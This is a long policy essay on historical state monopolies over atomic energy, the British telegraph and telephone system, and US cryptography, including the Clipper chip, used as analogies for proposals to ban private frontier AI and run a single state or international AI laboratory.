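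Nuclear weapons remained closed to private companies. According to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the 1954 law made no substantial change to the rules on making and holding them. Disclosing, receiving and tampering with restricted data also remained crimes. For decades, the government also kept control of enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 until the uranium is useful as fuel or in a bomb. Companies could own the uranium, but they had to pay the Commission to enrich it.

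The Commission now had to promote and regulate private nuclear power, and people increasingly doubted that it could do both. In 1974 Congress abolished it and divided its work between a safety regulator and a research agency (Department of Energy, 2025). A single AI agency that both trained models and judged their safety would have the same conflict of interest from the start.

### The Baruch Plan

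While Congress was debating the domestic monopoly, the US government proposed an international one. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed a plan drafted by consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They did not think inspections alone could stop countries from cheating, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own and run all uranium mines, refineries and plants producing fissionable material. Only the Authority would be allowed to do research with military uses.

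Ownership would have made violations easier to recognize. Inspectors would not have had to work out what a country's uranium mine was for, because any mine not run by the Authority would have been a violation. Countries could still have operated power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs, though denaturing turned out to be technically impossible. The Authority would have spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the agreement collapsed.

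Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate at the United Nations, presented a revised version on 14 June, calling it "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). His version left more of the mining and refining to private industry, under licence or inspection by the Authority. It also added swift punishment for violators, which the great powers could not veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would instead have banned atomic weapons, required existing ones to be destroyed within three months, kept the veto and left each country to punish its own offenders. In December the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan by ten to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

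Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about AI and think several causes were each probably enough to produce that failure. One was the order of the steps. The Baruch Plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, but the United States would give up its bombs only at the end, so it could have learned Soviet secrets and then withdrawn. The Gromyko treaty had the opposite problem, because the United States would have disarmed before it had much assurance about other countries.

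Inspection was another difficulty. The United States wanted enough access to be sure that there was no secret Soviet programme. But that access would also have revealed targets for American bombers, and Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in the country at all. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied one side without seeming to threaten the other's existence.

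Neither government much wanted an agreement. After August 1945, Stalin had committed the Soviet Union to building a bomb. Many American officials believed their bomb protected Europe and gave them diplomatic power, and they expected to keep their lead for years. Baruch's insistence on abolishing the veto made compromise harder and achieved little, since a country that broke the treaty would have faced the threat of war with or without a veto.

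The 1946 Act was formally compatible with the American plan for international control, because one section provided that any later treaty would override the Act where the two conflicted. But Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the domestic debate harmed the international one. Conservatives who wanted military control at home sided with the military against international control, and scientists who might have improved the American plan spent much of 1946 lobbying Congress. Zaidi and Dafoe don't think better negotiation would have saved the plan. They consider success likely only under very different conditions, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, or two countries with equal military power.

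Zaidi and Dafoe think AI development is harder to verify than nuclear development, and its dangers are harder to see. They also note that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, while more capable AI may keep bringing an advantage. But they judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other, and had less sharply opposed interests, than in 1946. This comparison relies on one negotiation with an unusually suspicious dictator. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. After the 1946 plan failed, governments did agree to something of that kind with the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which had far less power than the Authority would have had.

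Without an agreement, the United States could have kept its monopoly on the bomb only by force. Several generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a longtime campaigner for peace, called for threatening it with war. The government did not try this because the public was tired of war, an attack would probably have led to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and officials overestimated how long the Soviets would take to build a bomb.

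### Why the ban held at home

The monopoly held inside the United States. No American company seems to have tried to make fissionable material in secret, which would have been very difficult. Uranium was fairly scarce, the Commission was the only legal buyer, and turning it into bomb material required enormous plants. According to a government report quoted by History News Network, the United States produced 1,045 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from 1945 to 1996, all at three facilities. Officials could easily monitor so few sites, especially since the government owned them. This history doesn't show whether AI chips and data centres would be as easy to control.

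Much of the ban's success came from conditions that already existed in 1946 rather than from enforcement. There was no private atomic industry to close. The government owned the plants, which it had built during the war, and was the only customer for what they made. The companies with the necessary skills could earn money by running the plants under contract, and they had no product to sell to anyone else.

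Frontier AI is different on each of these points. Zaidi and Dafoe list private development first among the reasons the nuclear analogy may mislead, and add that the economic value of atomic energy was still unclear when governments were deciding how to control it. The 1946 ban took away a business that companies might want someday, while a ban on frontier AI would take away one that already has around a billion users at a single company. The atomic ban was never tested against strong commercial demand, because Congress began to lift it as soon as companies seriously wanted to build reactors.

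## The British Post Office's telegraph and telephone monopoly

In 1870 the British government took over the private electric telegraph industry and ran it as a Post Office monopoly. Ten years later a court ruled that the monopoly also covered the telephone, which had not been invented when Parliament passed the law. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which started with no private rivals, the Post Office had to deal with companies that already had customers, as a state AI programme would.

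### Buying out the telegraph companies

In the 1860s several companies sent Britain's telegrams. Chambers of commerce thought the companies charged too much, and newspapers resented their control over news sent by wire. Most messages within Great Britain cost between one and two shillings, depending on distance, and many telegraph offices were on the edges of towns. Frank Scudamore, a senior Post Office official, wanted the Post Office to buy the companies, put a telegraph in every money-order office and charge one shilling for twenty words to anywhere in the country.

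The expected price kept rising. Scudamore's first estimate, in 1866, was £2.4 million. In 1868 the Chancellor of the Exchequer gave Parliament a figure of £4 million, then raised it to £6 million in July. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he explained that the companies were more profitable than officials had realized and that the government was now buying more, including a cable to the Continent. The Telegraph Act of 1868 offered the companies twenty times their annual profits. *The British State Telegraphs* (1907) recounts that the companies opposed the bill until they heard these terms and then supported it, so the committee examining it heard witnesses from only one side. The book's author, a former University of Chicago economist, wanted to warn Americans against public ownership, but most of the book's figures come from official reports.

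In July 1869 the Postmaster General, the Marquess of Hartington, estimated that taking over the telegraphs would cost £6.75 million. By 1875 the government had spent about £10 million, according to the economist W. Stanley Jevons. The telegraph companies received about £5.8 million, close to Hartington's figure, and most of the overrun came from railway claims and work on the network. Railway companies had a claim to the telegraph business along their tracks once the telegraph companies' leases ran out. Hartington had allowed £700,000 for this, but the railways eventually received around £2 million. Extending and rearranging the network cost another £1.7 million, against an allowance of less than £300,000. Anyone estimating the cost of buying out AI companies could similarly underestimate the claims of other businesses, because AI companies rent much of their hardware.

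The legal monopoly was a late addition. In 1868 the committee voted six to one against it. The government expected low prices to keep rivals away and thought the possibility of competition would keep the Post Office alert. A year later Hartington asked for a monopoly to protect the Post Office from a company "opposing them on some very remunerative line", as Hansard records. With a single national price, profits from busy routes had to cover losses in villages. A private company could have undercut the Post Office between two large cities and left it serving the villages at a loss. The Act of 1869 included the monopoly, though businesses could still run private wires for their own messages.

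### More telegrams, and a loss on them

After the Post Office took over in February 1870, the number of telegrams rose quickly, from about 6.5 million in 1869 to 19.3 million in 1874–75 and 26.5 million in 1879–80. The average price of a telegram fell from 2s 2d to 1s 2d. Including railway stations that accepted public messages, *The British State Telegraphs* gives 3,381 offices in 1869 and 5,336 in 1880, a rise of 58%. Newspapers reported a rise from about 2,000 to 5,600, but the 2,000 figure seems to leave out these stations.

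Scudamore had promised a profit of £200,000 to £360,000 a year before interest. The telegraphs made £303,456 in the first year, but the profit fell every year, to £36,725 in the fifth. Jevons, who had supported the purchase in the 1860s, now called it, financially, "a blunder". He thought Scudamore had relied on a false comparison with letters. A postman can carry a hundred letters almost as easily as one, but clerks had to receive, transmit and write out every telegram, and a messenger had to deliver it. Between 1871 and 1874 traffic grew by 81% and working expenses by 110%.

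Some people replied that the telegraph made no real loss, because a telegram saved its sender more than it cost. Jevons answered that senders could then afford to pay the full cost themselves, and taxpayers had no reason to subsidize them.

From 1879–80 to 1883–84 the telegraphs earned enough to pay the interest on the government's borrowing, which suggests the purchase price had not made profit impossible. The House of Commons then overruled the government and cut the minimum charge from a shilling for twenty words to sixpence for twelve. It also pressed for higher wages for postal workers, who could vote. After the 1906 election, the president of the telegraph clerks' association said nearly 450 of the 670 members of the Commons had promised to support an inquiry into postal pay. From 1892–93 to 1905–06 the telegraphs' revenue fell short of even their running costs, by a total of about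 £2 million.

### How the telephone became a telegraph

The Post Office could have entered the telephone business at the start. Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated the telephone to it in 1877, and its chief electrician urged it to secure the rights. *The Growth and Development of the Irish Telephone System* (Litton, 1961) reports that the Post Office then asked the Treasury for permission to rent out Bell's telephones and waited about six months for an answer. By then a private company had formed to use Bell's patent. Another followed in 1879 with a telephone designed by Thomas Edison.

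When the Bell company opened London's first telephone exchange that year, the Post Office saw a threat to its telegrams and went to court. The 1869 Act defined a telegraph as including "any apparatus for transmitting messages or other communications by means of electric signals". In *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London*, the Edison company argued that Parliament could not have meant to include a machine that did not yet exist. Telegraphs in 1869 sent clicks in code, whereas the telephone carried a human voice by an entirely new process. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supported this argument in testimony in January 1880. He had once written a very general definition of the telegraph for an encyclopaedia, but said he had not had anything like the telephone in mind.

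The court ruled for the government on 20 December 1880, holding that a telephone was a telegraph within the meaning of the Acts. A minister later described the court's wording to Parliament as "very wide", according to Hansard. The monopoly later also covered wireless telegraphy.

The ruling depended on how Parliament had described the technology. If the Act had defined a telegraph as a device for sending coded clicks, the telephone companies would probably have won. Drafters of an AI law face the same choice between narrow and broad definitions. A ban on training neural networks above a certain size could miss a new method that needs less computing power, but a ban on any system that performs intellectual work could give the state control of inventions nobody has thought of yet.

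### Licences, royalties and the takeover of 1912

The Post Office had won a monopoly that it lacked the money to use. It wanted to open its own exchanges across the country, but the Treasury, afraid of the expense, let it do only enough to bargain with the companies. It therefore licensed them. The Bell and Edison companies had merged into the United Telephone Company, which dropped its right to appeal in exchange for a licence to operate in London. The terms were strict:

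- The company paid the Post Office 10% of its gross revenue.
- It could not build trunk lines, which connect one town's exchange to another's.
- It could not open public call offices.
- It had no right to run wires over other people's land.
- The Post Office could compete with it and license others to do so.

In 1882 the Postmaster General offered licences to any responsible applicant, but United still held the main patents and threatened to sue newcomers. The patents gave United a near-monopoly alongside the legal monopoly Parliament had granted the Post Office. In 1884 the Post Office withdrew many of the restrictions, letting companies operate anywhere in the country and build trunk lines. United paid dividends of 13% to 17.5% between 1886 and 1889. It then merged with two other companies to form the National Telephone Company, which soon controlled nearly all of Britain's telephones.

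By 1892 the telephone was taking so much business from the telegraph that the government changed its policy again. It bought the company's trunk lines for £459,000 and confined the company to local service. The Post Office hoped income from long-distance calls would offset its losses on telegrams. Complaints about the company's service also contributed to the decision, according to *A History of the British Post Office (BPO)*.

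In 1905 the company and the Post Office agreed that the state would buy the whole system when the licence expired at the end of 1911. The price would cover the equipment but not goodwill or future profits. The company claimed £20.9 million, and arbitrators awarded £12.5 million. These terms were much harder than those given to the telegraph companies, which had received twenty years of profits, and they left the company little reason to renew equipment it was about to lose. Litton reports that when the Post Office took over on 1 January 1912, it found an acute shortage of exchange equipment and underground cable, much of it in a "quite deplorable" state. Repairs had barely begun when war broke out in 1914.

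Frontier AI companies would probably cut long-term investment in the same way if a government announced that it would take them over in six years. Some supporters of a ban would welcome those cuts, but the state laboratory would inherit companies that had underinvested.

### The international evidence

*Returning to Victorian Competition, Ownership, and Regulation* (Wallsten, 2005) tested how state monopoly, competition and regulation affected European telephone systems before the First World War. Countries where telephone companies competed, and where the government did not threaten to seize their assets, had more telephones and lower prices, even in rural areas. Wallsten also found that the main predictor of state control over telephones was whether the state was already involved in the telegraph.

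An earlier version, Wallsten's *Ringing in the 20th Century* (2001), describes the method and uses data on European countries from 1892 to 1914 and on countries around the world in 1913. Wallsten adjusted for income per person, because richer people buy more telephones. Where the data allowed, he also controlled for lasting differences between countries, such as geography, and for changes that affected every country in the same year. State monopolies were associated with substantially fewer telephones and higher prices for long-distance calls. Licences that let the state take a company's assets had similar effects. The run-down equipment that followed Britain's 1905 agreement shows how that could happen.

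These are correlations across a fairly small number of countries. The method can't rule out the effects of other things that changed within a country at the same time as its telephone policy, such as the growth of its cities. The 1913 comparison is weaker because it covers a single year, so it can't remove lasting differences between countries. It is reassuring that governments seem to have taken over telephones mostly because they already had telegraphs, not because demand for telephones was low. But a government with a large stake in the telegraph may also have been slower and more bureaucratic in other ways.

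Simple counts show how far Britain was behind. The figures are telephones per 1,000 people, from a Swedish handbook for 1913 and from ministers' answers in Parliament for later years (Hansard (1926), Hansard (1930) and an answer giving Hansard figures for 1945):

| Date | Britain | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 16 | 39 | not given |
| About 1925 | 33 | 69 | 142 |
| January 1930 | 42 | 83 | 169 |
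| 1945 | 86 | 183 | 211 |

Sweden had about 2.4 times as many telephones per person as Britain in 1913, a year after the takeover, and about twice as many in 1930 and 1945. Britain's lag therefore began under the licensed private companies and continued under full state ownership without getting much worse. The United States had four times as many telephones per person as Britain in 1930 and about two and a half times as many in 1945, though depression and war make those years hard to interpret.

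Neither Sweden nor the United States is a simple example of private competition. In about 1893, Sweden led the world in telephone service with a mixture of private companies, cooperatives and a state network, according to Purple Motes' *leaders in the early spread of telephone service* (2010). The state network grew from about 5,000 telephones in 1890 to 159,000 in 1913, according to Guinchard's *Sweden* (1914), and by the start of 1913 it had roughly two-thirds of the country's telephones. Some of this growth came from buying private networks. An earlier handbook, *Sweden. Its People and its Industry*, complained that private development had stopped outside the Stockholm area and that other countries were catching up.

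The United States had far fewer telephones per person than Sweden while Bell's patents protected a private monopoly. The patents expired in 1893 and 1894, many independent companies entered the market, and by 1914 the country had more than twice as many telephones per person as Sweden. Wallsten notes in *The Origins of Telecommunications Regulation* that Bell later bought up independents and moved towards a legally protected, regulated monopoly. The American figures for 1930 and 1945 are therefore weak evidence about competition.

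### What the monopoly did well

The strongest case for the monopoly comes from the telegraph. Before 1870, telegraph managers admitted to Parliament that they turned down extensions that might eventually pay, because their shareholders expected good dividends. The Post Office already had buildings and clerks in small places, so it could add a telegraph for a modest increase in the clerks' pay. It charged remote customers the same price as everyone else, although people sending short-distance messages in London lost a sixpenny rate.

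The monopoly also removed duplicate wires that competing companies had built along the same routes. Duplication was a problem for telephones too. Purple Motes quotes an estimate that more than half of Americans lived in places with two unconnected exchanges between about 1904 and 1914. A shop that wanted to reach everyone in such a town needed two telephones. But the government could have required the companies to connect their networks without taking them over. Nor did a merger guarantee savings. Scudamore had promised that one set of managers would cost less than four, but a Treasury inquiry later found that the Post Office employed comparatively more supervisory staff than the separate companies had.

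The rural record for telephones was worse. Wallsten found poorer rural service under state monopolies. In Ireland, then part of the United Kingdom, Galway had an exchange from 1897 but no trunk connection until 1914. The Post Office had lost money extending the telegraph to villages ahead of demand. For telephones, the Treasury insisted on evidence of demand first.

### Where the harm came from

State ownership best explains the telegraph's losses after the mid-1880s, because Members of Parliament could win votes by lowering prices and raising wages while taxpayers covered the losses. State ownership explains Britain's shortage of telephones less well. Sweden's state network grew about 32-fold in 23 years, and Germany, where the state ran the telephones, had 19 telephones per 1,000 people in 1913, compared with 16 in Britain.

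The Post Office's efforts to protect the telegraph did more damage to the telephone. They were the reason for the court case and for licences that at first kept the companies from connecting towns. The royalty taxed every call, whether or not the company made a profit, and the Post Office counted the money as telegraph income. Cheap, taxpayer-subsidized telegrams probably also reduced demand for long-distance calls. A state AI laboratory that had spent billions on one kind of model would have a similar motive to hold back a better kind developed by someone else.

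The Treasury's budget rules caused harm of their own. In the early 1880s it instructed the Post Office not to act "in anticipation of public demand". This is a poor rule for a telephone network, because few people want to join before there is anyone to call. Independent Ireland kept a version of this rule. For years officials refused to build a line to Belmullet, on the west coast, because they could not be sure it would pay. They built one in 1940 as part of urgent wartime work. Traffic grew rapidly, and by 1961 the town had three circuits, with plans for twelve.

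These causes overlap, since the government had telegraph income to protect only because it had bought the telegraphs. Private owners also did some of the harm by using patents to keep out competitors.

### The end of the monopoly

The Post Office remained a government department until 1969, when it became a public corporation. State telephone monopolies were normal in Europe by then, and Cave (2019) says they brought some benefits but also a good deal of inertia and inefficiency. In 1981 Parliament split off the telephone business as British Telecom and allowed the government to license competitors. The government licensed one, Mercury, the following year. In 1984 Parliament abolished British Telecom's exclusive rights and created a regulator, and the government sold just over half of the company's shares.

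Money was again part of the reason for the sale. While the state owned British Telecom, the company's borrowing counted as government borrowing, so ministers who wanted to reduce public debt also had to limit spending on new exchanges. A private company could borrow without adding to public debt. Most households still had no other supplier for years after the sale, so for them a mostly private monopoly replaced a state one.

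## US control of cryptography and the Clipper chip

Until the 1970s, intelligence agencies in the United States and a few other countries employed most of the people who understood advanced cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret. When university researchers caught up, the US government tried to slow the spread of their methods, and in 1993 it offered its own encryption, the Clipper chip. This case fits the ban-and-build pattern only partly, because the government mainly restricted exports and Americans could still write, sell and use any encryption they liked at home.

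### How the agencies lost their lead

The National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952, makes codes for the US government and breaks other countries' codes. In practice it had a monopoly on cryptography research, because it hired the specialists and classified their work, and few people outside the agency had a reason to study the subject. No law gave it this monopoly, and cryptography had no equivalent of the nuclear rule that made information secret from the moment someone thought of it.

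Banks began to need encryption in the early 1970s, and IBM designed a cipher that the government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough, and critics suspected that the agency wanted a cipher it could break. But IBM had discovered a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had strengthened DES against it. IBM kept the method secret after discussions with the NSA, and academics did not publish it until about 1990, some sixteen years after IBM found it.

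Secrecy failed much sooner for public-key cryptography, a more important idea. With older ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could write to each other safely. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, which uses a public key to encrypt a message and a private one to decrypt it.

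In a toy example of RSA, the receiver picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, the sender works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The private exponent is the number that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. It is easy to find for someone who knows the two primes. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11, but a typical RSA product has 617 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor one that large on an ordinary computer.

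Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, had already found all of this. James Ellis showed in 1970 that encryption without a shared secret was possible, Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the Diffie-Hellman method in 1974. GCHQ made little use of the discoveries and did not acknowledge them until December 1997. Secrecy gave it a lead of two to four years on the working methods before people without access to its files reinvented them.

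### Patents, papers and grants

The US government had several ways to discourage outside research without banning it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office could order inventors to keep their applications secret if a defence agency asked, and anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for a cipher device. A group of inventors in Seattle received one for a voice scrambler. Newspapers reported both cases, and the government lifted the orders within months.

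The year before, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer had written to the professional body for electrical engineers to warn that papers at a coming conference might break arms export law. The agency said Meyer had acted alone. Stanford's lawyers nevertheless advised Hellman to present two students' papers himself, since the university could defend a professor more easily. He did, and nobody prosecuted him. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the export rules to stop private scientists from publishing would violate the constitutional right to free speech.

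The NSA then turned to persuasion. It tried to take over the funding of some cryptographic research, including part of a grant for Adleman, who objected. In the early 1980s it also set up a voluntary system in which researchers could send it papers before publication, and it could ask for changes but not require them.

### Encryption as a weapon

Export controls had more effect. The government listed strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad, and the NSA advised on who should get one. From 1992, software companies could get quick approval for certain products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one of these keys in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

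Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore produced a version with 128-bit keys for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. Many Americans also ended up with the weak version because it was easier to obtain. The controls thus weakened encryption within the United States, although using strong encryption there was legal.

Export controls on encryption were hard to apply to software because people could copy it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charges. Officials allowed the export of a textbook with encryption programs printed in it but refused a licence for a disk containing the same programs, so volunteers shipped PGP's code out of the country as printed books and scanned the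 pages.

By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that export controls were losing them sales to foreign competitors while protecting nobody. Federal judges ruled in a lawsuit by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that computer code was speech, though the appeals court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most commercial encryption, of any key length, after a single technical review.

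The controls probably delayed the use of strong encryption for several years, which would have helped the NSA read foreign messages. They also left a lasting weakness. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could make modern browsers use them.

### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T planned to sell a device that would encrypt ordinary calls with DES. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) feared that criminals would buy it and make wiretaps useless. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced an alternative, a chip that encrypted calls but let the government unlock them with legal authorization. AT&T agreed to use it.

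The NSA designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. Skipjack used 80-bit keys, which gave it about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES. Each chip had its own serial number and permanent key. The government split this permanent key into two parts, each useless without the other, and deposited one with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other with the Treasury. This arrangement was known as key escrow.

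At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a temporary key for the conversation. Each chip encrypted the temporary key with its permanent key and sent the result down the line, together with its serial number and a short checksum. Police who had recorded the call could read the serial number, show both agencies that they had authority for the wiretap, and collect the two parts of the permanent key. They could then use the permanent key to decrypt the temporary key, and the temporary key to decrypt the conversation.

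The government made the Clipper chip a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. Companies could export devices with the chip to most countries, while exporting comparable private products required a licence that was hard to get. This was the closest the government came to restricting a private product to favour its own, and the restriction applied only to foreign sales.

### Who bought it, and why the government gave up

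The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of AT&T's devices, but hardly anyone else wanted them. Each cost more than $1,000, and both people on a call needed one. The Defense Department also bought cards with a related chip for its own messages. NIST received 320 comments on the proposed standard, two of which were favourable.

Many critics objected to the escrow, which would create a store of keys that spies or corrupt officials could steal. Foreign customers also had no reason to buy a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt. Others distrusted a cipher they could not examine. The government let five outside experts study Skipjack, and they found no serious flaw, but everyone else had to trust their finding. Criminals could also avoid the chip by using other encryption software, such as PGP. Supporters such as the computer scientist Dorothy Denning replied that many criminals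 are careless and would use whatever was sold in shops, an argument that depended on the chip becoming common.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the escrow mechanism. The receiving chip used a checksum to confirm that the sender had included the information police needed to decrypt the call. But the checksum was only 16 bits long, with 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random data until some of it passed. This took about 42 minutes on average on a prototype card. The call would then be encrypted normally, but the police could not decrypt it. The delay made the method awkward for telephone calls but more practical for email. The flaw was not in the Skipjack cipher itself, and the designers could have used a longer checksum, but it embarrassed the National Security Agency, which had asked the public to trust a secret design.

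In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore told Congress that the administration would look for alternatives to the Clipper chip for computer networks. Officials spent the next few years promoting "key recovery", in which private companies could hold the spare keys. In 1996 they offered to make it easier for firms to export 56-bit products if the firms promised to build such systems. The United States came closest to a domestic ban in September 1997, when a House committee approved a bill that would have outlawed selling encryption without a means of access for police. The full House never voted on it.

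Clipper failed mainly because buyers could legally choose encryption without a government key. A domestic ban would have removed many of these alternatives from American shops, but it would not have made foreigners buy the chip or stopped Americans from downloading foreign software. A state AI model with built-in monitoring would face similar resistance wherever people could still get a privately developed one.

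### The request to AI companies in 2026

AI has again made cryptographic research a subject of dispute between the government and private laboratories. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described two attacks that researchers had found with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

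Later discoveries stayed secret. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

On 2 December the NSA (2026) announced that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement quoted by Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, the NSA and two other federal bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

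The next day the New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had gone further in private weeks earlier, asking OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the story.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement that neither announced nor denied a pause. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect the official post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were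 also adding safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks.

Press accounts differ on whether the companies complied. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that it was unclear whether all of them had. Reuters, also citing unnamed sources, reported in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) that all three were pausing, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's almost at a standstill since November. The NSA was also reportedly considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users could do and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

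### Whether a pause makes sense

The case for the request is that a new method of attack is most dangerous before the world's encryption has been replaced. Replacement takes years, and the NSA notes that some devices may be impossible to update, while adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. China could not steal an attack that the companies had not developed. According to Geo News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly accepted the government's authority in this area and called code-breaking a "huge national security issue".

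Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but not slower research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that ciphers earn trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause would leave defenders ignorant of weaknesses that an adversary might find anyway. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is common among cryptographers. In July Willison had quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was still choosing its new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's point in their statement, which suggests they were uneasy about slowing down.

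The older cases support each side a little. Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of public view for about sixteen years, so keeping an attack secret can work, but GCHQ's public-key methods stayed exclusive for only a few years. The interval may be much shorter now. One of Reuters's sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, and many other organizations will take longer. If the 90-day estimate is roughly right, a pause that began in October could not keep China from obtaining these attacks before the replacement was finished. It could still stop a rival from stealing a finished attack and avoiding the work of finding it.

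Goldwasser's objection loses some force if the small team is allowed to keep looking for weaknesses and warn the people who need to fix them. But the NSA also breaks codes, so if it saw every finding first, it would have a reason to keep some weaknesses secret. One of Reuters's sources said foreign researchers at American companies might even lose access to their own results if the government classified those results.

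## Proposals for one international AI laboratory

Since 2023 several researchers and campaigners have proposed that governments jointly run one laboratory for the most capable AI and forbid anyone else to develop it. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have done something similar with atomic energy. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the proposal most fully. Other designs also call for joint development but would ban less work outside the laboratory, or ban it later. No government appears to back a joint laboratory with a ban, although seven European governments announced one without a ban in December 2026.

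### What MAGIC would ban

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. Exclusive means that no other organization in the world could lawfully train a model with more than a set amount of compute, and they suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, or 20 times the limit, so the ban would have stopped companies from repeating their past work as well as from going further. Grok 4 later used about 500 times the limit. The proposal does not address whether OpenAI could have kept running GPT-4.

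Countries that joined would order cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs, and would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues think the order would require no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. The order would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips, but members would need a separate rule for companies like SpaceXAI that train in their own data centres. To make the ban last, members would also have to track AI chips. They would refuse to export chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

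Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would stay legal. Hausenloy and colleagues were not very worried about general models below the limit either, because people supervised what those models did. This view was more reasonable in 2023 than it is now, when developers train even small models to act as agents. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a compute limit works only while compute is a good guide to what a model can do. If better methods let developers train dangerous models with less compute, members would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would make more ordinary research illegal.

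### What MAGIC would build

MAGIC's researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to produce one that was equally capable and provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable models. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

Nobody has proved a frontier model safe, and researchers do not agree on what a proof would have to show. Taken literally, the rule could keep MAGIC at its first step for decades. The arrangement would then resemble Barnett and Scher's Halt, with the addition of a research institute. But governments that had just closed a profitable industry would face pressure to accept weaker evidence.

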